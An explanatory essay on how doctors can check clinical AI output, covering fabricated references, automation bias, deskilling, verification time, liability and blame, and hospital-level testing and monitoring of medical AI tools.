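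References have been a weak point of language models for years. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that when GPT-4 was tested with access to a search function, its sources did not support 30% of its individual statements. Newer models answer medical questions far better, but their references can still be unreliable. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on an orthopaedic exam, yet one-third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented.

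Both correct and incorrect answers had bad references, which limits what a doctor can learn from checking references. If she rejected every answer with a bad reference, she would discard many correct answers and still accept some wrong ones that had good references.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct judgement comes with an unsupported reason. Three OpenAI models assessed 97 randomised trials for flaws in design or reporting that could bias the results. After neighbouring grades were merged, the models agreed with human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time, but the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of the models' answers and explanations.

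These figures, which Ashoo presents as evidence about AI-generated medical assessments, come from a narrower task. The models assessed how well researchers had run their trials, and no doctor was deciding how to treat a patient. The support figures may also be too low. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and normally gave it only five short passages from the trial report for each answer, so it could have missed support elsewhere in the report. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test, which could have biased the comparison between them. A doctor who can't find a model's reason in the source can't infer from that alone that the conclusion is wrong.

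### When doctors and software do better together

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors with good AI support diagnosed images of skin lesions more accurately than either doctors or the software alone. The least experienced doctors gained the most. Checking should work this way, with the doctor and the software making different mistakes, and the doctor accepting the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

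The same researchers also found that faulty advice from the software misled doctors at every level of experience, including experts. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor who usually follows a good system will do better on average but will be wrong more often when it fails. Whether she gains overall depends on how often the system fails, which she usually doesn't know.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The researchers wrote careful prompts when they tested the model alone, which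 the doctors may not have done, so some doctors probably saw worse answers. But the result suggests that a doctor who is less accurate than the system she is checking can make the final diagnoses less accurate by overruling it.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gave clinicians a better way to examine the evidence. It estimated dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. It also showed how the risk had changed from visit to visit and which measurements had influenced it most. A clinician who doubted the role of a low albumin level, for example, could display the patient's albumin history alongside the risk curve.

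Sixteen people, mostly doctors but also nurses and medical students, assessed five real cases with the system and five without it. The researchers included cases in which the model was wrong. Senior clinicians probed the data more actively, which Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification", and tended to take slightly longer. Junior clinicians used the system more as a way to organise their thoughts.

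The participants reported less mental effort and more confidence with the system, but their accuracy was about the same. The senior clinicians evidently tried to challenge the model, but the experiment doesn't show that they caught more of its errors. With only 80 assessments in each condition, it could have missed a modest improvement. The rise in confidence is still a little worrying, because it gives people less reason to recheck assessments that are no more accurate.

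*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial similar in design to the one in Pakistan, found a more promising result. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

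The cues indicated how far doctors should rely on a recommendation, whereas the explanations in the earlier experiments were meant to show why the model had made it. The cues are probably more useful to a doctor with little time, who can spend most of it on the recommendations marked red. But the improvement came from additional systems, and the doctor now also depends on the traffic light being accurate. If all four models have learned the same outdated drug dose, the light will still be green. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

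### Losing the skill to check

A doctor can usually recognise a wrong output only if she could have produced a better one. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, her checks will become less effective over the years. AHRQ calls this loss of ability deskilling, and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually becomes less proficient or confident at reading images without software.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting adenomas. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months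 before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Three months also seems a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill. They may have grown used to a program drawing their attention to suspicious spots, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the effect on patients examined without the software would have been the same.

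Note-writing software may also weaken checking. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who leave their notes to AI may therefore remember less about their patients. A doctor relies on her memory of the visit to notice a made-up symptom, so a tool that drafts her notes could gradually make its own errors harder for her to spot.

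### The verification dilemma

If a doctor has to repeat the work to check an AI output, the software saves her no effort, but if she does less, she may miss an error. Ashoo raises the first problem, asking why doctors should use AI at all if verifying its recommendation means reading the studies and reaching an independent conclusion.

If a clinic's software produces 1,000 outputs and 50 (5%) are wrong, doctors who catch 15.8% of the errors, as the junior clinicians did, will find about 8 and miss 42. At two minutes per output, the checking takes about 33 hours, or roughly four hours for each error caught. It reduces the share of wrong outputs only from 5% to 4.2%.

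The general formula is

checking time per error caught = t / (p × d)

where t is the time spent on each output, p is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the share of errors that the doctor catches. The result changes a lot with p and d. In the table, every check takes two minutes.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the doctors catch | Caught per 1,000 outputs | Passed per 1,000 outputs | Checking time per error caught |
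|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8% | 8 | 42 | 4.2 hours |
| 5% | 82% | 41 | 9 | 49 minutes |
| 0.5% | 15.8% | 0.8 | 4.2 | 42 hours |
| 0.5% | 82% | 4 | 1 | 8 hours |

The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what counts as one output. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in AI-written clinical notes, both counted per sentence. At 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors are independent.

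The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that doctors never change a correct output to a wrong one. If they did so for just 1% of the 950 correct outputs, they would introduce 9 or 10 new errors, more than the 8 they removed.

Suppose the doctors check more thoroughly, spending ten minutes on each output to work out the answer for themselves, and catch 90% of the errors. They remove 45 errors in 167 hours, or about 3.7 hours per error, which is slightly less than with the quick check. But if the task took ten minutes before the clinic bought the software, the software saves the doctors no time.

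The 15.8% may be too low for senior doctors. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced. The emergency doctors in the discharge trial, who were treating their own patients, removed most of the unsupported statements but missed most of the wrong abbreviations. A hospital therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of error that matters to it, rather than another single figure.

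Newer models also change the calculation because they make fewer mistakes. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that the hallucination rate on medical questions fell from 15.8% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for GPT-5 with its "think longer" option. (This 15.8% is an error rate, and it matches the junior clinicians' detection rate only by coincidence.) A similar tenfold improvement would take the hypothetical clinic from 50 errors to 5, a much larger reduction than the quick check achieved. But doctors would take ten times as long to find each remaining error at the same detection rate, and that rate might fall, either because doctors had grown less vigilant or because the errors a better model still makes are harder to recognise.

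The dilemma is weaker for tasks in which checking is easier than doing the work. If software marks a spot on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at it in a few seconds. A doctor can delete an invented allergy almost as fast as she reads it. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen shows where to look. To find a tumour that the software missed, the radiologist has to read the whole image. To notice that a discharge summary leaves out a new drug, the doctor has to remember the drug or go back to the chart.

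A doctor can also make her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's. Her judgement is then independent, and she can re-examine the cases where the two diagnoses differ. This is a sensible use of AI if the aim is to catch more disease, and it might justify the extra time. But it doesn't reduce the doctor's work, since she does the whole task herself before she sees the AI's answer.

The junior clinicians were no better at spotting dangerous errors than harmless ones. This weakens the argument that a weak check is worth having because it catches the worst errors, even though it would be reasonable to spend four hours to stop a fatal overdose. If something other than the doctor could identify the doubtful outputs, she could review only those and spend ten minutes on an output when two are not enough.

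## What checking costs doctors in time, liability and blame

Checking AI output for errors takes up a clinic's hours. The doctor who does the checking can also be sued over errors she misses, and patients may blame her even if no court does. Buhr and colleagues ask how to bridge reliability gaps without overburdening doctors, and "overburdening" could mean demands on their time and attention, legal liability, or blame.

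Time, liability and blame are best considered separately, because reducing one can increase another. If a hospital lets software report normal chest X-rays by itself, its radiologists save time. But if they remain legally responsible for the reports, they become liable for mistakes on images they never saw.

### Time and attention

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make checking quick. A language model drafts a report on how well a patient with a chronic disease is keeping up with medicines and home measurements. Each part of the draft appears next to a chart of the data behind it, so a doctor can compare a sentence about blood pressure with the readings without opening another screen. The doctor edits and approves the draft before the patient receives it.

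Three physicians each reviewed eight AI-drafted reports and rated them from 1 to 10 on 12 questions. A score of 5 meant the draft was equivalent to their usual practice of writing the report themselves, which typically takes 15 minutes or more. The drafts averaged 4.86. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern, yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, which is statistically indistinguishable from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" because doctors who are responsible for a report have to verify all of it, so even accurate drafts save them little time.

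This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The physicians rated time on a questionnaire rather than having it measured, and their ratings differed (the three averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38). All three were fully accountable, so they couldn't be compared with doctors who weren't. They may have read everything because the system was new to them, or because 14 of the 24 cases were urgent. In a better test, the hospital would formally accept responsibility for half of the reports, and researchers would measure whether doctors reviewed those faster.

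Doctors can also do the opposite and give up on checking. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, argue that clinicians have a "verification budget", a limit on the mental effort they are willing to put into checking software. When errors demand more effort than that, some reject the tool completely, including one who described the output as "untrustworthy garbage".

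The idea comes from a study of Reddit, in which Atiku and Olakotan screened 2,645 pieces of text posted to seven forums for health workers in 2024 and 2025. They kept 39, all from five discussions, that described using AI documentation tools after the initial rollout. They didn't measure a budget, and their sample can't show how common the problem is, because people who are annoyed with a tool are probably more likely to post about it.

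A doctor has time to check only a limited number of AI outputs carefully. Suppose she can spare 20 minutes a day for checking, and a careful check takes two minutes. She can check 10 outputs carefully. If the clinic's software produces 60 a day, she can either check one in six carefully or look at each for 20 seconds.

The hospital can make this worse by filling the time the software saves with more patients. Atiku and Olakotan quote a clinician whose new job came with AI tools and a demand to "eventually see at least 21 patients a day, 5 days a week". That leaves doctors with more drafts to check and less time for each. AHRQ warns that people over-rely on automation particularly when short of time, and that clinicians may review outputs less carefully to get the relief the tool promised. Atiku and Olakotan therefore want contracts to reserve some of the saved time for staff and to put a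 price on verification.

### Liability for following and for ignoring

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, treats AI like any other diagnostic tool, according to Law360, and makes medical professionals "responsible for ensuring accuracy and veracity of evidence-based conclusions". The policy isn't binding, but JD Supra advises healthcare providers to take note of it because the Federation's members, the boards that license and discipline US doctors, have the authority to regulate how doctors use AI.

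Doctors can't do what the wording literally requires, even for a potassium result. The Federation may mean only that they should notice when a result doesn't fit the patient, but doctors can't tell from the sentence how much checking is enough.

A doctor can make a mistake either by following the software or by ignoring it. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses. The software is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on about 260 cases. If the doctor always followed the software, she would be wrong in about 80 of those cases, and if she always ignored it, she would be wrong in about 180.

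| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the software disagree in 260 cases. If she always keeps to her own view, she misdiagnoses 200 patients, and 180 of them can complain that she ignored a correct output. If she always defers to the software, she misdiagnoses half as many, but 80 of those 100 can complain that she abandoned her own correct judgement. To avoid both kinds of complaint, she would have to know in which of the 260 cases the software was right.

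Christopher Myers and two co-authors object that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors and also to decide, case by case, when to override it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. In *JAMA Health Forum*, they call this demand "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Myers says he often hears doctors complain about these systems: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

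Their article is an argument rather than a study, and some of the remedies they suggest, such as simulation training and checklists for evaluating AI outputs, would add to doctors' workload. Their most useful suggestion is probably that organisations track clinical outcomes, work out where AI helps and where it doesn't, and tell the doctors. This would give the doctor in the example some idea of which disagreements to worry about.

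It is less clear how often a court would find such a doctor negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines this question for diagnostic software in English law. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The later *Bolitho* case established that this opinion must have a logical basis.

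Berz argues that a doctor doesn't breach her duty merely by disregarding a system that is statistically better than doctors. Such systems are usually compared with an average doctor, and she may be better than average. A claimant would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive for this particular patient and doctor, which is rarely possible. A system that performs well on average can also perform poorly for a minority of patients.

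According to Berz, a doctor has to justify departing from an AI system's output only if certain conditions are met. The system must have regulatory approval and suit the patient. Either a body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the English health service, must have endorsed it, or doctors must generally accept it. The doctor must also be able to learn, in clinical terms, why the system produced the output. Berz says doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. So if a tool lacks such endorsement, an English doctor probably runs a greater risk by following it than by ignoring it.

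In one of Berz's scenarios, a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the clinician orders no further tests, and the delay causes the patient irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally count as reasonable. But relying on it might be negligent if nobody had validated it on patients like this one, or if a heat map of the scan contradicted its result. When a mistake could be very serious, the clinician may be obliged to investigate just because the tool gives no visible reason for its output.

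Berz wants to move part of the burden of justification to the people who design, approve and endorse these systems, but her exceptions return some of it to doctors. Doctors often can't find out which patients the developers tested a tool on. Heat maps did little to help clinicians notice a biased model in the pneumonia experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, and Berz accepts that such aids can overwhelm doctors. If a hospital adds heat maps, a claimant's lawyer may therefore be able to cite one more thing the doctor failed to notice.

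Berz also wants clinicians to record AI outputs and how they weighed them, because courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to create or keep evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer hadn't carried out mandatory noise measurements, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. This approach is fair to patients, who would otherwise struggle to prove anything about an opaque system. But if the doctor with 60 outputs a day spends 30 seconds documenting each, the notes take half an hour, which is more time than she had for checking.

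Berz's analysis doesn't cover generative AI, so it leaves open what a doctor owes a patient when signing a note that a language model drafted. The doctor's insurance may not help, because malpractice policies often exclude incidents involving AI while covering human errors, according to a 2024 article cited by Zhang and colleagues.

In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn that doctors could end up absorbing the liability for a system's errors, though they don't count lawsuits where this has happened. The risk is easy to see in the brain tumour case, where the patient knows the clinician's name but may not know that software was involved.

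### Who is to blame

A doctor who wins in court may still have to face the patient's family. Philosophers usually say that someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts or was at fault for not knowing them (the epistemic condition), and had enough influence over what happened (the control condition).

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has proved him wrong several times, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. This patient is like one of the 80 in the table. The radiologist couldn't tell that the output was wrong and had no control over how the system had reached it. The developers couldn't have predicted this mistake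 either. If nobody had both the knowledge and the control needed to be responsible, the result is a responsibility gap.

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Giubilini (2025) explains in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci think a doctor who chooses to rely on AI can be responsible for what follows. Tigard adds, much as London does, that people hold each other responsible even though human judgement is often opaque too. Giubilini doesn't take a side. He thinks the answer depends on what people mean by "responsible".

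Someone can be responsible for harm without being to blame for it. Maximilian Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own but still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes neither. Kiener explains that the driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, while the person at the door had no such obligation about vases. He calls the driver "answerable". There is no gap in this kind of responsibility when a doctor relies on a wrong AI output, because she has a professional obligation to prevent harm to her patients and so is answerable even if she isn't to blame.

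The radiologist could tell the family that he used a system that was better than he was at diagnosing such tumours. This would be a good answer, but he can give it honestly only if he has evidence of how well the system works. If nobody has tested it on similar patients, or nobody has told him the result, he can only say that he assumed it was reliable. A reliability gap therefore makes answerability a greater burden, because the doctor still owes an explanation but doesn't have the facts to give one.

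Lang and colleagues believe the gap is real and want several parties to voluntarily take responsibility, even though those parties aren't strictly to blame. They call this shared responsibilization and divide the work into four parts.

| Responsibility | Who should take it on |
|---|---|
| Anticipating where and for whom the system will go wrong | Developers and their companies |
| Preventing an error from happening again | Developers and their companies |
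| Explaining the system's recommendations to patients | The hospital and its staff |
| Making amends for harm | The hospital and its staff |

They consider the objection that this puts the radiologist in an unfair double bind. If the system is more accurate than he is, he arguably ought to defer to it, but then he must bear the cost when it is wrong. They reply that nobody would bear the cost alone, and that everyone involved chose to build or use the system knowing it would make some mistakes.

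The division sensibly makes developers responsible for predicting and correcting errors, since they have the test results and can change the software. But a radiologist often doesn't choose the system, so it seems unfair to say that he accepted its mistakes. The duty to explain is also awkward, because Lang and colleagues identify the gaps using the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can explain why an opaque system produced a given output. The hospital's staff could still tell the patient how often the system is wrong and admit that they can't explain its output.

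Lang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist tell the patient he is sorry to have failed in his responsibility as a doctor. Many patients would probably appreciate this decent gesture, but some might hear it as an admission of negligence, so an apology meant to settle the question of blame could increase his liability. They recognise this risk, but reply that doctors who use more accurate tools should make fewer errors and so be liable less often overall. That may be true on average, but it doesn't remove the legal risk to a doctor who apologises for a particular error.

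The public seems to blame both doctors and hospitals for harm involving AI. Myers and his co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw the physician as most liable, ahead of the healthcare organisation, the vendor and the regulator. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and others published two studies of such reactions in *npj Digital Public Health* (2026). According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved in the harm than when only a human physician was. The reaction was weaker if they saw the physician as actively working with the AI rather than just relying on it.

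These findings are compatible, because using AI can increase the blame a hospital gets while the doctor still gets the most. People who consider legal action also may not sue. But the Cambridge result gives hospitals a reason to make sure patients see that a doctor reviews the software's output, even if she lacks the time or information to find its mistakes. In that case, her review mainly protects the hospital, while she spends time on it and takes the blame for what she misses.

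### The case for keeping doctors accountable

Doctors may get too much of the liability and blame, but Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* against relieving them of both. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) sets out their case. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks and will keep improving, but they distinguish diagnosing a disease from deciding how to treat it. A treatment decision has no single correct answer, because it depends on which risks the patient should accept.

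Guidelines and trials are also based on populations that many patients don't resemble. A patient may have several diseases at once, or care about something the trial didn't measure. Parsons and Rodman write, "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", but someone has to take responsibility for the deviation.

They also think that accountability leads to better decisions. A doctor who knows she will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

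Software may forecast, for example, that chemotherapy would make the watch repairer's breast cancer less likely to return. But he fears losing the feeling in his fingertips, so his doctor may still advise against it. If the cancer returns, he should be able to ask her why she did. A software company couldn't answer him, since it never discussed his work with him. If nobody had to answer for such advice, doctors would also have less reason to find out what their patients care about.

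This is a strong argument for keeping doctors accountable for treatment decisions, but not for the accuracy of the software. The doctor can explain why she gave more weight to his fingertips than to a small reduction in risk, but not why a forecast was wrong for a man if the developers tested it almost entirely on women. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs 60 outputs a day after looking at each for 20 seconds has a stake in the outcomes but hardly reasons about the decisions, so by their standard she doesn't really own them.

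The two kinds of accountability aren't always easy to separate. The doctor bases her advice on the forecast, so she should notice if it clearly conflicts with everything else she knows about the patient. A GP has the same duty with a strange potassium result, but nobody expects her to test the laboratory's machines. The American College of Physicians also expects organisations to do part of the work. In a September 2026 position paper, summarised by epocrates, it calls local governance of AI essential because the FDA's review of devices is still quite limited.

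Others expect doctors to drop out of some decisions altogether. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, writing in *JAMA*, think superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030. One of the four is a venture capitalist and another runs the health company Curai, so they may have a commercial interest in this. Parsons and Rodman could accept the prediction about accuracy and still ask who would answer to the patient. If no doctor takes part in a decision, the hospital or the AI company would have to.

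### A test for remedies

These arguments suggest judging any proposal for bridging the reliability gap by whether it requires of doctors only what they can know, control and have time to do. Knowledge and control are the two conditions for responsibility, so it is unfair to blame doctors for something they could not know or control. Time matters too, because a doctor who can check any one output may not have time to check all 60.

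| What a remedy might ask of a doctor | Can she know it? | Does she have time? | Can she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an invented allergy from a draft note | Yes, if she remembers the visit | Yes | Yes |
| Find every error in 60 drafts a day | Only some of them | No | Yes, for those she finds |
| Guarantee that a dementia forecast is accurate | No | No | No |
| Tell a man that the developers hardly tested the software on men | Only if someone tells her | Yes | Yes |
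| Keep the software accurate after an update | No | No | No |
| Report a missed diagnosis that she hears about | Yes | Yes, if the form is short | Yes |
| Discuss with a patient which risks he would accept | Yes, by asking him | Only if the appointment is long enough | Yes, together with him |

Several of these answers depend on the hospital. It could, for example, show a doctor on her screen how few men the test included. She may have time to check drafts in a clinic with 15 patients a day but not in one with 21. So when a doctor lacks something she needs to carry out a proposed duty, the hospital can supply it or give the duty to someone else.

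Doctors can't fairly be held responsible for following the software if their hospital allows them to override it but reprimands those who do so often, because they don't have real control over the decision.

A remedy can avoid burdening doctors and still be bad for patients. The easiest way to spare doctors is to let the software run unchecked, which would leave its errors in place. If a remedy relieves doctors of a task, such as measuring how often the software is wrong on the hospital's own patients, someone else with the data, staff and authority to do that task must take it over.

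## Hospitals and shared bodies that test systems for doctors

A hospital is the obvious place to measure how often software is wrong about its patients, because it holds their records and can switch the software off. Doctors already rely on others to test drugs. A GP who prescribes a blood pressure tablet relies on the people who ran the trials and the regulator that reviewed the results, and she expects to hear if doctors elsewhere discover a new side effect.

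Some side effects are so rare that they only emerge after a drug goes into wide use. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, mention the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccines, which doctors linked to blood clots during the vaccination campaign. The trials were still useful, but someone had to keep monitoring the vaccines afterwards.

Clinical AI has had much less testing of either kind. Lunde found few prospective trials of FDA-cleared devices, and 62% of the studies he did find were observational, with small and rather uniform groups of patients. The same software can also work well in one hospital and badly in the next, so somebody has to test it again locally, which no hospital has to do with pills.

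### Reasons to rely on the people behind a system

Theunissen and Browning think a doctor most needs to know why she should rely on the people who built and installed a system, and that the dispute between supporters of explanations and supporters of accuracy scores leaves this out. They call the answer an institutional explanation, which covers the system's purpose, how clinicians helped design it, how it performed in real use, what remains uncertain and when somebody will next audit it.

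One of their examples is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, which doctors thought must be wrong. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively. But a doctor who took "low risk" to mean "can go home" could have done serious harm. She couldn't have seen the danger from an accuracy score, and a list of the most influential features would only have shown her that asthma mattered. Someone who had gone through the data with clinicians needed to tell her that the low risk depended on these patients getting their usual care.

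They also describe a friend of one of them who had been through successful but gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors said that a computer system predicted a much lower chance of recurrence if she had another round, and pressed her to agree. The doctors couldn't tell her how its developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is only an anecdote, but a doctor could read out all of these answers in a minute if the hospital had written them down.

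Makers could supply some of the answers. Jonathan Kron, who runs an AI company that interprets blood tests, told TechTarget that every product should have a "nutrition label" listing its data sources, known failures and the date of the model's last change. But a label from the maker can't show a doctor how the product performs in her own hospital.

An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the Covid pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from Epic that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody outside the company had tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at the time, because the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed and doctors knew far more, so relying on the untested algorithm was no longer reasonable.

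Hiekel (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing trust from reliance. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, she argues that trust is the wrong attitude to AI and that reliability is the right aim, which calls for robust "technovigilance". The word resembles pharmacovigilance, the continuing watch for a drug's side effects once it is on sale. She also expects technovigilance to help the relationship between patient and doctor. That seems plausible, because a doctor who can point to someone else's continuing checks no longer has to vouch for the software personally.

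### From purchase to withdrawal

A hospital considering a sepsis predictor should first decide what an alert is for and who will respond to it. Suppose a team of nurses will examine every flagged patient and has time for 20 a day.

The hospital then runs the software silently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines this as logging the outputs without showing them to anyone who makes decisions, then comparing them with what happened to the patients. Because nobody acts on the alerts, they can't prevent the event they predict or prompt care that makes them look right. NYU Langone Health's chief health informatics officer says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that it watches new tools in the background "for months at a time". NYU Langone then shows live alerts to a small group of doctors, who judge whether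 the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

A silent run can reveal basic problems. Theunissen and Browning describe Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photographs. But clinics produced many blurred or dark photographs, which the software often misread or couldn't read at all, and this made extra work for the nurses. A few weeks of silent running on the clinics' own photographs would probably have exposed the problem.

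Suppose the hospital's silent run lasts 90 days and covers 10,000 patients, of whom 500 develop sepsis. The results at two possible thresholds are:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Flagged per day | 44 | 17 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 400 (80% of all cases) | 300 (60% of all cases) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 20% |

The low threshold catches more cases of sepsis, but the nurses could see fewer than half of the patients it flags. The hospital must either hire more nurses or choose the high threshold and accept that the software will miss 40% of cases. The software's maker can't choose for the hospital, because the answer depends on the hospital's staffing.

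The next step is to compare groups of patients. Suppose 50 of the 500 sepsis cases were on the cancer ward, and the software caught only 15 of them (30%), compared with 285 of 450 (63%) elsewhere. With 50 cases, the true figure for the ward could be between about 19% and 44%, but even 44% is well below 63%. Perhaps chemotherapy disturbs the blood counts that the software uses. The hospital could leave the software off on that ward, or use it with a warning.

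Medicine has skipped this step before. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, often overestimate it in people with darker skin. Theunissen and Browning note that the original tests took place in a mostly white community, and that a study drew attention to the size of the problem in late 2020, when hospitals were relying on these devices to identify Covid patients in danger.

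Before launch, the hospital also needs to set alarm limits, which determine how bad a result must be before someone investigates. Tight limits cause false alarms, because measured performance varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a Covid diagnostic system whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. With a limit of 0.68, the hospital would have investigated a system that was doing about as well as usual.

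*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes handling this with formal statistical tests, so that the hospital knows how often to expect a false alarm. It recommends one test for changes in the incoming data and another for worse performance. The first is useful because it doesn't have to wait for patients' outcomes. Even with good tests, a hospital that tests 50 systems every month and accepts a 5% false alarm rate will investigate about 30 false alarms a year. Ashish Atreja told TechTarget that organisations will have tens to hundreds of algorithms.

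After launch, hospitals can learn about the software's performance from doctors' disagreements with it. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that recording each time a clinician overrode the AI was among the most valuable safeguards in its national triage service. This adds little work for doctors, since they have to override a wrong output anyway. But it misses the errors that doctors accept, so the hospital still has to follow up some patients whose doctors agreed with the software.

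Finally, the hospital needs a way to stop using a tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, calls for predefined triggers to retrain, restrict or withdraw a tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for a rollback plan and a new validation after any major update. Hospitals would be wise to agree on all this before launch, because a year later the nurses may have organised their shifts around the alerts, and the manager who bought the software will have reasons to keep it.

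### The Stanford programme

Stanford Health Care, a large academic health system in California, has published more about its methods than most. Its data science team described them in *Standing on FURM ground* (2024), where FURM stands for "fair, useful and reliable models". The FURM assessment estimates what a tool would achieve given its output, the planned response and the staff's capacity to carry out that response.

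Shah lists the steps in FURM in *Creating Fair, Useful, Reliable and Models in Healthcare*. Staff state the need, review ethical concerns, make a business case, define the use, estimate its usefulness and analyse the workload it would create. For software that analyses heart ultrasounds, for example, Stanford would calculate how many more cardiologists it needs, according to Michael Pfeffer, its chief information officer. "Let's do the calculation before we roll something out and create chaos," he says in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* reports that Stanford has applied FURM to tools as different as an early detector of blocked leg arteries and a risk model for cancer patients.

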